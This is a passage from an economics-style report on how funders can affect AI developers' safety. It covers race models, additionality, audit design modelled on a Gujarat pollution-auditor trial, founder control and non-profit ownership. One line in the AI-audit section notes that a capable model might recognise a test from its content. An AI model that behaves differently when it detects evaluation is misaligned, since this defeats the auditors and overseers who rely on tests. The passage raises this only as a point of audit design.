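| It fears disaster more, and the safety tax is high | Either developer | Depends on the case |

Funding the less safe of two developers can reduce the risk of disaster more than funding the safer one, because they respond differently to pressure. Suppose Alder has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster and Birch has an 85% chance, so the chance that both avoid one is 81%. Funding Alder might raise its chance to 97% but panic Birch into cutting corners, which lowers Birch's chance to 78% and the joint chance to 76%. If the funder backs Birch instead, the pressure on Birch eases and its chance can rise to 90%, while Alder's falls only to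 94% because Alder refuses to cut corners. The joint chance is then 85%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that pressure on a developer that is behind affects how safely it works. Players in the paper's two-person race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. But the players were individuals, and a company's managers may respond differently.

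The result shows that a funder who finds a slightly more careful developer can't assume that funding it will reduce the overall risk. That doesn't mean funders should reward carelessness. The model covers a single round, and a funder known for backing careless developers would give others a reason to become careless. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. Their model also assumes that everyone knows how careful each developer is.

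### When customers pay for failures

Competition can improve safety when the companies that use AI bear the losses from its failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety work to add, and competes for customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, only the firm using it bears the loss. The provider benefits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

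Each firm has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the provider's investment doesn't cover. If the provider invests *n* and a firm invests *k*, the firm's effective safety investment is *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *ρ* is below 1 because general safety training only partly suits each firm's needs. Suppose each firm wants an effective investment of 100 and *ρ* = 0.5. If the provider invests 2,500, it supplies 50 and each firm adds 50. If a subsidy raises the provider's investment to 6,400, it supplies 80 and each firm adds only 20, so the total doesn't change. Tsoy therefore finds that subsidies should go to the firms while they are still investing, and to the provider once they have stopped.

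The provider tends to invest less than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. While the firms are still adding their own safety work, a provider that captures half of the gain through subscription fees invests only a quarter of the best amount for the industry if *ρ* = 0.5. The firms tend to invest more than would maximise industry profit, because each wants fewer costly failures than its rivals, an advantage that disappears when they all invest. Once the firms have stopped investing, intense competition between them can push the provider to overinvest too.

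These comparisons concern industry profit, so a level that is too high for the industry may still be too low for the public. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. Firms have an incentive to invest because they pay for accidents, but they would pay for only a small part of a catastrophe.

### How much of the money is additional

A funder's money can displace other funding, just as the provider's safety work displaces the firms' own. Additionality is the part of a funder's money that changes a developer's total resources after other funders adjust. If a funder withdraws $1 billion from Alder and others replace 90% of it, Alder loses only $100 million. A little-known laboratory would lose $800 million if others replaced only 20% of the same sum.

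The investors who replace the $900 million may take some of it from money they would have given to Birch. If they take $300 million this way, the withdrawal leaves Birch with a loss three times as large as Alder's. Investing in Alder can likewise help Birch more than Alder. Suppose a funder puts $1 billion into Alder and displaces $900 million from other investors. If a third of the displaced money goes to Birch, Alder gains $100 million and Birch gains $300 million.

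Nobody can observe the replacement rate directly, because it depends on what other investors would have done. But if investors offer a developer more than it wants to raise, the rate is probably high. Even then, a funder can make a difference through the terms it offers. If it accepts non-voting shares and the investor it displaced would have demanded a board seat, it changes who controls the developer without changing how much the developer raises.

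Buying existing shares gives a developer no new capital. If a fund buys $1 billion of shares from early employees, the money goes to the employees, who could invest it in a rival or give it to safety research. The purchase helps the developer only indirectly, for example by raising the share price. If the price rose by 1%, the developer would raise an extra $100 million from a later issue of shares that would otherwise have sold for $10 billion.

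Computing power is harder to replace than cash when chips are scarce. A supplier that reserves 10,000 chips for Alder has 10,000 fewer to sell to Birch. A public computing scheme would affect rivals this way only if it used chips they would otherwise have bought.

### Funding a careful developer to stay at the frontier

Some people want to keep a careful developer among the leaders because they think others will build dangerous AI anyway. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, summarises the argument as "if we don't build it, then they will" and disputes it. If the argument is right, a careful leader could use its advantage to test for longer and could study dangers that appear only in the most capable systems.

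Critics object that another strong competitor speeds up the race. In Gan's baseline, which assumes all laboratories are equally careful, keeping a third laboratory in the race raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Gan also finds that if one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. They may speed up slightly if the prize is small compared with what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins.

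Suppose, with invented figures, that only the first developer to reach some very high level of capability can cause a disaster. A developer called Alder has a 20% chance of being first. The chance of disaster is 5% if Alder is first and 15% if a rival is, so the overall risk is 13%. Funding doubles Alder's chance of being first to 40%, but the extra pressure on its rivals raises the chance of disaster if one of them is first to 17%. The overall risk falls to 12.2%. If the rivals' figure had risen above about 18.3%, the funding would have increased the overall risk.

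The funder may also be wrong about Alder. If Alder is as careless as its rivals, with a 15% chance of causing a disaster, the same funding raises the overall risk from 15% to 16.2%. The funder reduces the risk by 0.8 points if it is right and adds 1.2 points if it is wrong, so it should be more than 60% confident that Alder is careful before funding it. The race models above don't deal with this uncertainty, because the only thing a developer can hide in them is how capable it is.

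The example also assumes that a developer in second place is harmless. If Birch can cause a disaster after Alder has won, Alder's lead doesn't protect anyone from Birch's system. Supporters then have to assume that a careful leader can change its rivals' behavior. The leader might help establish a common rule, such as the coordinated slowdown that the heads of several AI companies supported in September 2026. Another option is to change developers' incentives directly. Tan (2025) concludes in *The Suicide Region* that the race will stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin.

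Both sides also need to be consistent about additionality, the difference the money makes compared with what would have happened without it. Supporters have to believe that the money will change who leads without speeding up the frontier much, which is plausible if it mainly draws chips and researchers away from less careful developers. Critics have to believe that it will speed up the whole field, which is more plausible if it pays for new data centres or leads other investors to put more into AI. If others would provide 90% of the money anyway, both the benefit and the harm shrink to about a tenth, unless the displaced money goes to Birch.

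## Experiments with hidden quality, auditors and authority

The models in the preceding sections mostly assume that people respond shrewdly to incentives. Experiments show where people behave differently. The most useful experiment for AI funders took place in Indian factories, where researchers changed who chose and paid the inspectors.

### A simulated market for AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose among AI systems when some are of poor quality. They recruited 330 people online, each to make 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each correct answer earned about ten cents.

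Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. The researchers put three, six or nine lemons in the pool and did not tell participants how many there were. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A low label therefore always meant a lemon, while a high label left some doubt. If a share *λ* of the systems are lemons, the chance that a system with a high label is good is

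(1 − *λ*) / (1 − *λ* + *λ*/3).

| Lemons in the pool of ten | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The labels did not noticeably change how often people used AI, but people with labels did better because they picked better systems when they used one. With six lemons in the pool, the labels turned an average loss from using AI into an average gain for anyone who followed them.

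Participants overestimated the number of lemons in the market when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of feedback barely helped. As a result, they used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. A separate group of 30 people faced nine lemons but had enough information to identify the one good system with certainty. They delegated only 58% of their decisions to it, although people usually get just 50–60% of such tasks right by themselves. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, distrust of AI or a wish to stay in control could explain this.

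For a funder, the experiment suggests that even an incomplete rating is worth having as long as careless developers are not too common. But funders face a harder problem than the participants, who found out immediately whether each answer was right. That made the simulated systems experience goods, and nobody gets such feedback about protection against catastrophe. The simulated sellers also couldn't leave the market or learn to earn a high label without improving, so the experiment tested how buyers choose and couldn't show whether careful developers would withdraw. Erlei and colleagues add that safety is harder to label than accuracy because it depends on context, unusual cases and deliberate attacks.

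### Liability, verification and competition

Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked with Matthias Sutter on a 2011 laboratory experiment to test their theory that either liability or verification is enough to keep sellers of credence goods honest. In the experiment, 936 students traded as buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap repair or an expensive one, and only the seller could tell which. The cheap repair cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. A repair was worth 10 points to the buyer if it worked and nothing if it didn't.

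The researchers switched four conditions on or off, which produced 16 versions of the market:

- Under liability, sellers had to provide a repair that worked.
- Under verification, sellers could charge only for the repair they had actually done.
- Under reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Under competition, buyers could choose among four sellers after seeing their prices.

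Without reputation or competition, liability raised the share of the time that buyers and sellers traded from about half to more than 80%. It also raised the share of possible gains from trade that they achieved from under 20% to over 80%. Verification alone hardly helped. The rate of undertreatment, in which a seller does the cheap repair when the buyer needs the expensive one, was 53% with neither safeguard and 60% with verification alone.

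Verification works in theory because sellers can win buyers' trust by setting prices that earn the same profit on both repairs. A seller who charges 6 for the cheap repair and 10 for the expensive one makes 4 either way. In practice, very few sellers did this, and most set prices that made the cheap repair more profitable. With prices of 6 and 8, for example, a seller makes 4 on the cheap repair but only 2 on the expensive one.

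If a developer gives a funder an accurate list of the tests it ran, the funder can verify what was done but not whether it was sufficient. The experiment suggests that the funder should also ask how much the developer gains by testing less. The funder could reduce that gain by paying for extra weeks of testing, so that a long test costs the developer no more than a short one.

Reputation had little effect on efficiency. Competition lowered prices and brought trade to its maximum, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable, because sellers without liability often did cheap repairs that didn't work. In theory, competing sellers with neither liability nor verification usually charge 3, too little to cover a repair that costs 6. Competition among AI developers could likewise lower prices for customers without making the public safer.

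With neither safeguard, 27% of sellers provided the right repair in all 16 rounds, even though cheating paid better. About as many always did the cheap repair and charged for the expensive one. Careful sellers can therefore exist in a market that rewards carelessness, but a funder still has to find them.

Liability in the experiment was much stronger than legal liability, because the rules made it impossible for a seller to leave the problem unsolved. Courts can only punish a failure after it happens, and the company may be unable to pay. So the result supports advance guarantees of adequate work, such as a compulsory minimum test, more than it supports lawsuits.

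### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors known to be lenient won more business.

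Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

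1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

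Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants that were audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat readings, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that range just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

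Results that cluster just under a limit can have an innocent explanation, because a plant has little reason to clean up more than the law requires. The researchers could rule this out only because they had the repeat readings. If a developer's danger scores all fall just below its own threshold, a funder would also need an independent test to interpret them.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, but only 14% were in that range in the repeat readings.

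These results give rough detection rates, the *d* in the earlier condition for deterrence. Under the old rules, about 44% of readings were really over the limit and auditors reported about 16%, so they caught roughly 35% of violations. Under the new rules, about 39% were over the limit and auditors reported 33%, so they caught roughly 86%. In the earlier example of Alder's shortened tests, with audits half the time, the same improvement in detection would lower the penalty needed for deterrence from about $1.1 billion to about $470 million.

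Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change. Funders may therefore gain more by changing how auditors are hired and paid than by looking for unusually honest auditors.

### Whether honest audits reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Capping a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules reduces the overall effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

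The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This is probably because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations. It threatened to close plants or ordered their power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. AI developers could also have little to fear from an honest audit if funders invest despite critical findings.

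Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. Plants bore part of the cost but the benefit went mainly to the public, which helps explain why plants would not have chosen such a system.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think each change depends on the others. If nobody repeated the readings, auditors could collect the higher fee without measuring anything. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business. And if the fee stayed low, even an honest auditor couldn't afford to do the job properly.

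When the accuracy bonus began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules, with no such jump at the other plants. The bonus was not randomised separately, so something else might have caused the jump, but the timing makes the bonus the most likely explanation.

Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. This is a reason for funders to pay for AI audits themselves. But shareholders who plan to sell their shares would also like a flattering report, so a central fund that belongs to neither developers nor funders is safer.

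The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The new rules also did not increase participation. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year under either system, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. A voluntary audit scheme for AI could similarly miss the most careless developers.

### Keeping control when giving it up would pay

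The Gujarat reform took a decision away from the plants, whereas deference requires funders to give up decisions willingly. People are often reluctant to do this. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) ran a game in which participants with the power to decide could keep it or hand it to someone else. Participants often kept it when handing it over would have earned them more, which suggests that they valued control for its own sake.

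People with control also put in more effort than was worthwhile, while many without it put in less than their own financial interest called for. In a lecture on an earlier version of the study, Fehr (2010) reported that a substantial minority of people without authority made no effort, and that people who were more averse to losses held on to authority more.

A funder that likes control may therefore keep it when deferring would serve its own goals better. In the earlier model of deference, a funder should defer rather than guess when the developer's bias is below 0.29. If the funder values being in charge as much as avoiding a loss of 0.05, it will defer only when the bias is below about 0.18. When the bias is between these two values, the funder keeps control and makes worse decisions than it would get by deferring. If the funder is a government acting for the public, the public bears the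 resulting losses.

Participants in the game held on to control even though they had no company or vision to protect. Founders may feel the same attraction to control, so a founder's insistence on it is weak evidence of a good plan.

The drop in effort supports Aghion and Tirole's argument that authority encourages initiative, so a funder that takes control should be ready to do more of the investigating itself. However, the participants were individuals playing a game, while an investment committee has to explain its choices to others, which could make it more or less willing to delegate.

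### Applying the Gujarat reform to AI developers

Funders and governments could adapt each part of the Gujarat reform to AI, but they would face obstacles that the pollution regulator did not.

| Part of the reform | Possible version for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A neutral body picks the auditor from an approved list | Few auditors are qualified, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems |
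| Payment from a central fund | Developers or funders pay into the fund in advance | Developers must agree to admit an auditor they did not choose |
| Unannounced repeat readings | A second team reruns a random share of the tests | The model may have changed, so the developer must keep an exact copy |
| Bonus for accuracy | Auditors earn more when the second team confirms their results | Two teams that use the same flawed test will agree with each other |

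Several of these obstacles arise because there are few leading developers. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, so losing one client was rarely a disaster. An AI auditor may have only five or six possible clients, so it has more to lose by offending one. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors in concentrated markets can have more reason to protect their reputations, but they think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets need oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client's business takes time to learn.

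Small numbers would also make a similar trial of AI audits hard to interpret. Suppose a government randomly placed three of six developers under new audit rules, and those three then turned out to be the safest. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so this would happen by chance one time in 20 if the rules did nothing. Researchers would learn more by randomising within developers, for example by drawing lots to decide which models a second team checks.

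Catastrophes are too rare to show whether an auditor was right. If five developers each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the first catastrophe would happen after about ten years on average. An auditor could write careless reports for most of that time without anyone noticing. In Gujarat, the colleges could contradict an auditor within weeks because they measured the same pollutants at the same place with the same methods.

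The Gujarat evidence applies best to facts about an AI developer that are easy to define, such as how many weeks its tests lasted, who could copy its model files and whether a second team gets the same test score. Most auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to report it truthfully, so better incentives solved much of the problem. Better incentives would help less when even an honest auditor does not know how to measure the danger, and AI has no agreed equivalent of a smokestack reading.

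Tests can also change the behaviour they measure. Gujarat's plants knew in advance when their auditor would visit and could run their filters that day. The colleges avoided this by arriving without notice. An AI auditor can hide the date of a test, but a capable model might still recognise the test from its content.

Most funders of AI developers can hire specialists, negotiate for information and study a developer for months, so they should be able to make better use of an incomplete rating than people making ten-cent decisions online. But their motives may matter more than their skill. Gujarat's regulator had a use for truthful reports and punished at least the worst polluters. An investor that expects to profit from a careless developer has little reason to commission an honest audit, however well it would understand the results.

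## Field studies of founder control and non-profit ownership

A company's motives depend partly on who controls it, so a funder would want to know whether companies behave differently when founders or mission-bound owners stay in charge. There are too few AI developers to study statistically, but researchers have compared thousands of companies in other industries.

Most studies of founder control measure what investors think a company is worth, which mainly interests funders who want a return. Skipping a precaution can raise that value while putting the public in more danger, so value is not a measure of safety. Studies of nursing homes are closer to the public's concerns because they count harm to the people who depend on the homes.

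### Startups whose founders stay in charge

Founders usually start with control and lose it as they raise money. In *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) find that entrepreneurs control a typical venture-backed startup's board when it is formed. After the second round of funding, the median board has an independent director with the tie-breaking vote, and venture investors take control later.

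In *The throne vs. the kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) asked whether founders who keep control end up with less valuable companies. He used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups from 2005 to 2012. Each company scored one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders held most of the board seats. He measured a company's value as the share price at its latest funding round times the number of shares that existed before the round.

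Wasserman reports that each point of founder control was associated with a valuation 17.1 to 22.0% lower. These percentages slightly overstate the difference, because the underlying estimates (−0.158 and −0.199 in natural logarithms) correspond to valuations 14.6% and 18.0% lower. On the smaller estimate, a startup worth $100 million with neither kind of founder control would be worth about $85 million with one kind and $73 million with both.

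The smaller estimate comes from comparing companies with themselves in different years, which was possible because about half of them answered the survey more than once. This removes the effect of anything about a company that stays the same, such as the quality of its original idea, but not of anything that changes. Wasserman accepts that causation could run in both directions, since investors are keener to join a company they already expect to become valuable.

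An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose founder control has no effect on a company's value. Fifty startups get good news and are worth $100 million each, and another 50 get bad news and are worth $50 million each. Investors buy into 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, and take control wherever they invest. The companies they control are then worth $90 million on average, and the companies that founders still control are worth $60 million. Founder control would appear to reduce a company's value by a third, even though it has no effect.

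Selection bias can also make founders look more effective than they are. If boards dismiss founders mainly when a company is in trouble, the companies that founders still run will be the healthier ones.

Control and value were not linked in startups up to two years old, but were strongly linked from the third year onwards. Wasserman's explanation is that founders are often good at developing a first product but less good at running a larger company. The pattern also fits the selection story, because investors have had less time to sort very young companies.

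The study suggests that an AI developer may find it harder to raise money if it keeps founders or a mission guardian in charge. Each point of founder control also went with about 26% less capital raised. Raising less is bad for the developer, but the public might benefit if the developer grew more slowly as a result. However, the median startup in the survey had raised $7 million, and investors competing to fund a leading AI developer may accept terms they would refuse elsewhere, as Anthropic's share sale shows.

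Wasserman also points out that outside investors can press a startup to grow faster at a higher risk of complete failure. A founder who refuses their money may therefore make the company safer for its employees and owners, though Wasserman did not test this.

### How many votes the founder holds

Founders can also influence a company through their votes as shareholders. Dawson, Paeglis and Basu (2018), in *Founder as Steward or Agent?*, studied 1,269 American companies that listed their shares between 1993 and 1996 and followed them for up to 19 years. They measured value by Tobin's *q*, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets.

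They found a convex, or U-shaped, relationship. If the founder's family holds a share *x* of the votes, their estimates imply that *q* changes by

−0.69*x* + 1.37*x*².

The curve is lowest when founders hold 25.2% of the votes. At that point, *q* is about 3% lower than in a company where the founder has almost none, a loss of $12.7 million for the average company in the study. The curve returns to its starting level at about 50%, so founder control is associated with a higher value only when founders hold a majority of the votes. Only a little over 9% of the sample had founders with a majority.

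Dawson and colleagues explain the shape by founders' power to resist other shareholders and the share of losses they bear. Other shareholders can restrain a founder with few votes. A founder with a very large stake bears most of the losses from his or her own mistakes and tends to feel responsible for the company. Founders in between may be strong enough to resist other shareholders while bearing only part of the losses. Companies in this middle range had less debt and were more likely to operate in unrelated industries, which suits a founder who wants to protect a personal fortune.

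The main threat to this reading is that founders decide when to sell. If they keep their shares in companies that are doing well, high value causes high ownership. Dawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which should affect the founder's stake and affect value only through it. They used company characteristics from around the time of listing, including a ranking by profit, and still found the U-shape. But early profits could easily affect later value directly. Their statistical tests showed no sign of this, though such tests can miss a flaw that all the instruments share.

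The differences are also small. A 3% change in market value is a poor reason to choose or reject an AI developer if the developers differ much in safety. The explanation for the benefits of majority control depends on founders bearing most of the losses, which they may not do if they have votes without a claim on profits.

### Dual-class shares

Founders can hold most of the votes while owning little of the company if it issues dual-class shares. Suppose the founders' shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. Founders with 10% of the shares then have 100 votes to the public's 90, or about 53% of the total. Economists call the gap between the founders' share of the votes and their share of the equity the wedge, and here it is about 43 percentage points. Google listed with ten-vote shares in 2004, and many technology companies have since issued similar shares.

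*The Determinants of Dual-Class Stock Structures at Innovative Firms* (Grinapell, 2020) tested whether founders choose dual-class shares to protect an idiosyncratic vision, as Goshen and Hamdani's theory predicts. Nobody can observe a vision directly, so Grinapell counted the news articles, excluding blogs and press releases, that mentioned a company's founders before it listed. The sample was 680 technology companies that listed in the United States from 2000 to 2015, of which only 62 had dual-class shares.

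An extra 477 articles (one standard deviation) raised the chance that a company had dual-class shares from about 9% to about 11.5%. The link was statistically significant only from 2004 onwards, and it was about 14 times stronger for American companies incorporated outside Delaware. It was not significant for the full sample under one standard statistical model, the logit, perhaps because so few companies had dual-class shares.

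News coverage may also measure founders' fame rather than their vision. Companies with more coverage sold their shares at higher prices, so famous founders may have been able to demand more control from eager investors. Grinapell argues that founders who plan to exploit shareholders are unlikely to attract favourable coverage. That seems optimistic, since Elizabeth Holmes had years of admiring coverage before journalists exposed her blood-testing company, Theranos.

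The founders of the leading AI developers are also famous. On this evidence, their fame may help them keep control, but it gives a funder no reason to think they will use that control carefully. Grinapell studied which structure companies chose, not how that choice later affected the companies or anyone else.

### Why founder control may age badly

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, followed American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. In a simple comparison, dual-class companies had lower values than other companies at every age. But dual-class companies tended to be larger and older when they listed, and to work in different industries, so the researchers matched 563 of them with single-class companies of similar size and profitability that had listed in the same industry within two years.

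The matched companies gave a different picture. At the end of the year in which they listed, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's *q* of 3.20, about 14% above the 2.81 of their matches. This advantage later disappeared. After adjusting for other differences between the matched companies, the researchers estimated these gaps:

| Year-end after listing | Dual-class *q* minus single-class *q* |
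|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 |
| 2 to 4 | +0.10 to +0.20 |
| 5 and 6 | About +0.10 |
| 7 and 8 | A discount appears |
| 9 and later | About −0.20 |

The early advantage was concentrated in companies whose founders still held a leading position and were under 50 when the company listed. Those companies also had the steepest later decline. Cremers and colleagues suggest that protecting a founder from impatient shareholders is most valuable while the founder's vision is unfinished. Later, they suggest, the founder has less to add, and a widening wedge means the founder bears less of the financial cost of self-serving decisions. The average wedge grew from 14.7 percentage points in the year of listing to 22.7 eight years later. Companies whose wedge had grown lost about 0.5 of *q* relative to single-class companies, while the loss at the other dual-class companies was smaller and not statistically significant.

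Reverse causation could explain much of this. Investors may be so excited about some companies that they accept dual-class shares in order to invest. The companies' value would then fall as the excitement faded, whatever their voting rules. Matching doesn't solve this problem, because two companies with the same size and profits can have very different prospects. The researchers found similar sales growth in both groups over the first three years, which is evidence against real differences in prospects but not against hype. They accept that they cannot rule out such explanations, though hype alone would not explain why companies with a growing wedge did worse.

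Founders rarely give up a dual-class structure, even when it seems to lower the company's value. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies had moved to one vote per share within nine years. A founder who owns 15% of a company would gain $150 million from a change that added $1 billion to its value, but would refuse if being in charge were worth more to them than that.

One remedy is a sunset clause, which lets the other shareholders vote, after a set time, on whether to end the special voting rights. The study suggests waiting at least seven years after listing. The clause would serve investors, but it could harm the public if it removed a mission guardian just as the developer's systems became more dangerous. A funder that cares about safety could instead ask for an independent body to review the guardian periodically. The funder could also watch for founders selling their shares while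 keeping their votes.

### Why non-profit status might reassure buyers

Founders with special shares still profit when their company cuts corners that outsiders cannot see. In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that non-profit status reduces the temptation to do this, which makes that status valuable to buyers who cannot judge quality. A non-profit can earn a surplus, but it cannot legally pay that surplus to the people who control it.

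Suppose a nursing home could save $1 million a year by employing fewer nurses without the residents' families noticing. The owner of a for-profit home could keep the money. The managers of a non-profit home have less reason to make the cut because they are banned from taking the profit, but they could still pay themselves higher salaries or spend the money on a grander building. Hansmann's argument therefore depends on somebody enforcing the ban. Non-profit managers may also have less reason to reduce real waste.

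Nursing homes are a good place to test the theory because many residents are too ill to judge their care or complain about it, and their families see only part of it. In 2009, Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies that compared non-profit with for-profit homes. All statistically significant differences favoured the non-profits in 40 studies and the for-profits in three. The rest had mixed results.

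Most of this evidence is observational, so it has the same weakness as the studies of founders. Non-profit homes may receive donations or attract healthier residents. Managers who care more about residents may also prefer to work for non-profits, in which case converting a careless home to a non-profit would not improve its care.

A funder choosing among developers could still learn something from their legal form if careful people are more likely to choose the non-profit form. A ban on taking profits deters founders who mainly want to be rich more than it deters others, so accepting the ban is a costly signal in Spence's sense. A funder that wants to improve an existing developer needs stronger evidence, because it has to know that changing the legal form would change how the developer behaves.

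Hansmann's argument applies only partly to an AI developer with a mission guardian. Such a developer usually raises money from investors who expect profits, and its managers and staff often own shares. The guardian may gain nothing from less testing, but the managers who decide how much testing to do can still gain a great deal. The guardian does not weaken that incentive, as non-profit status does for the managers of a nursing home. It can only restrain the managers, and to do that it has to find out what they are doing.

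### Private equity and deaths in nursing homes

The strongest evidence that owners' incentives can harm dependent users comes from private equity. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money, often along with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them within a few years. Their share of American skilled nursing homes grew from under 1% in 2005 to 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

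Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, used records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to study what happened to patients. They compared private equity with other for-profit owners, according to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021). The study therefore tests whether one kind of for-profit owner does more harm than another, and does not test the effect of non-profit status.

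The researchers had to deal with two kinds of selection, and their 2021 draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, describes how:

- Private equity firms choose which homes to buy, and may prefer homes that were already better or worse than others. The researchers therefore looked at how each home changed after its purchase, and compared this with changes at other homes over the same period.
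- Patients and their families choose homes too. Private equity homes took in patients with lower health risks, which would make those homes look safer than they were. The researchers used distance as an instrument, because people tend to pick a home nearby for reasons that have little to do with how ill they are.

"Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare: Private Equity Investment in Nursing Homes" found that private equity ownership raised patients' short-term mortality by 11%. If 100 of every 1,000 similar patients would have died under another for-profit owner, about 111 would have died under private equity. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell, which helps explain the increase. The 2021 draft estimated a 10% increase, implying 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

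The 11% estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and others may have fared differently. The estimate would be wrong if private equity firms bought homes that were already about to deteriorate, or if the patients who lived near those homes differed in ways that weren't recorded. These concerns are less serious than those about the founder studies, because the researchers addressed both kinds of selection directly and found staffing changes that could plausibly cause deaths.

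Nursing homes are heavily regulated, and inspectors can count nurses. If a change of owner can still lower hidden quality there, regulation alone may not protect the public from a similar change at an AI developer. A mission guardian could similarly count the people who test models for danger and the weeks they get before each release, and check whether either number falls after new investors arrive. The effect could be weaker at AI developers, though, because many of their investors hold minority stakes or non-voting shares, whereas private equity firms usually buy control of a nursing home.

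### Companies that foundations control

Foundation-owned companies are closer in form to an AI developer with a mission guardian. In Denmark, charitable foundations control several large businesses, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. These companies seek profits and some have outside shareholders, but the foundations that control them have no owners.

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has compared foundation-owned companies with others in several studies. In 2004 he and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than the rest, though economists might expect them to do badly because nobody at the top gets rich by running them well. In 2018 Thomsen and other colleagues found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often.

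Selection is again the main problem, because founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and the company's long life may reflect strengths it already had. Denmark also has special laws for these foundations and supervises them, so the results might not apply to a guardian that an American developer designed for itself.

The Danish record is reassuring for investors because it shows that a company can succeed commercially for decades under an owner with a charitable purpose. It is less reassuring for the public, because these studies measured financial performance and stability, not harm to outsiders. Low debt might help a developer afford a delay, but managers with secure jobs could use their freedom either to be careful or to ignore warnings.

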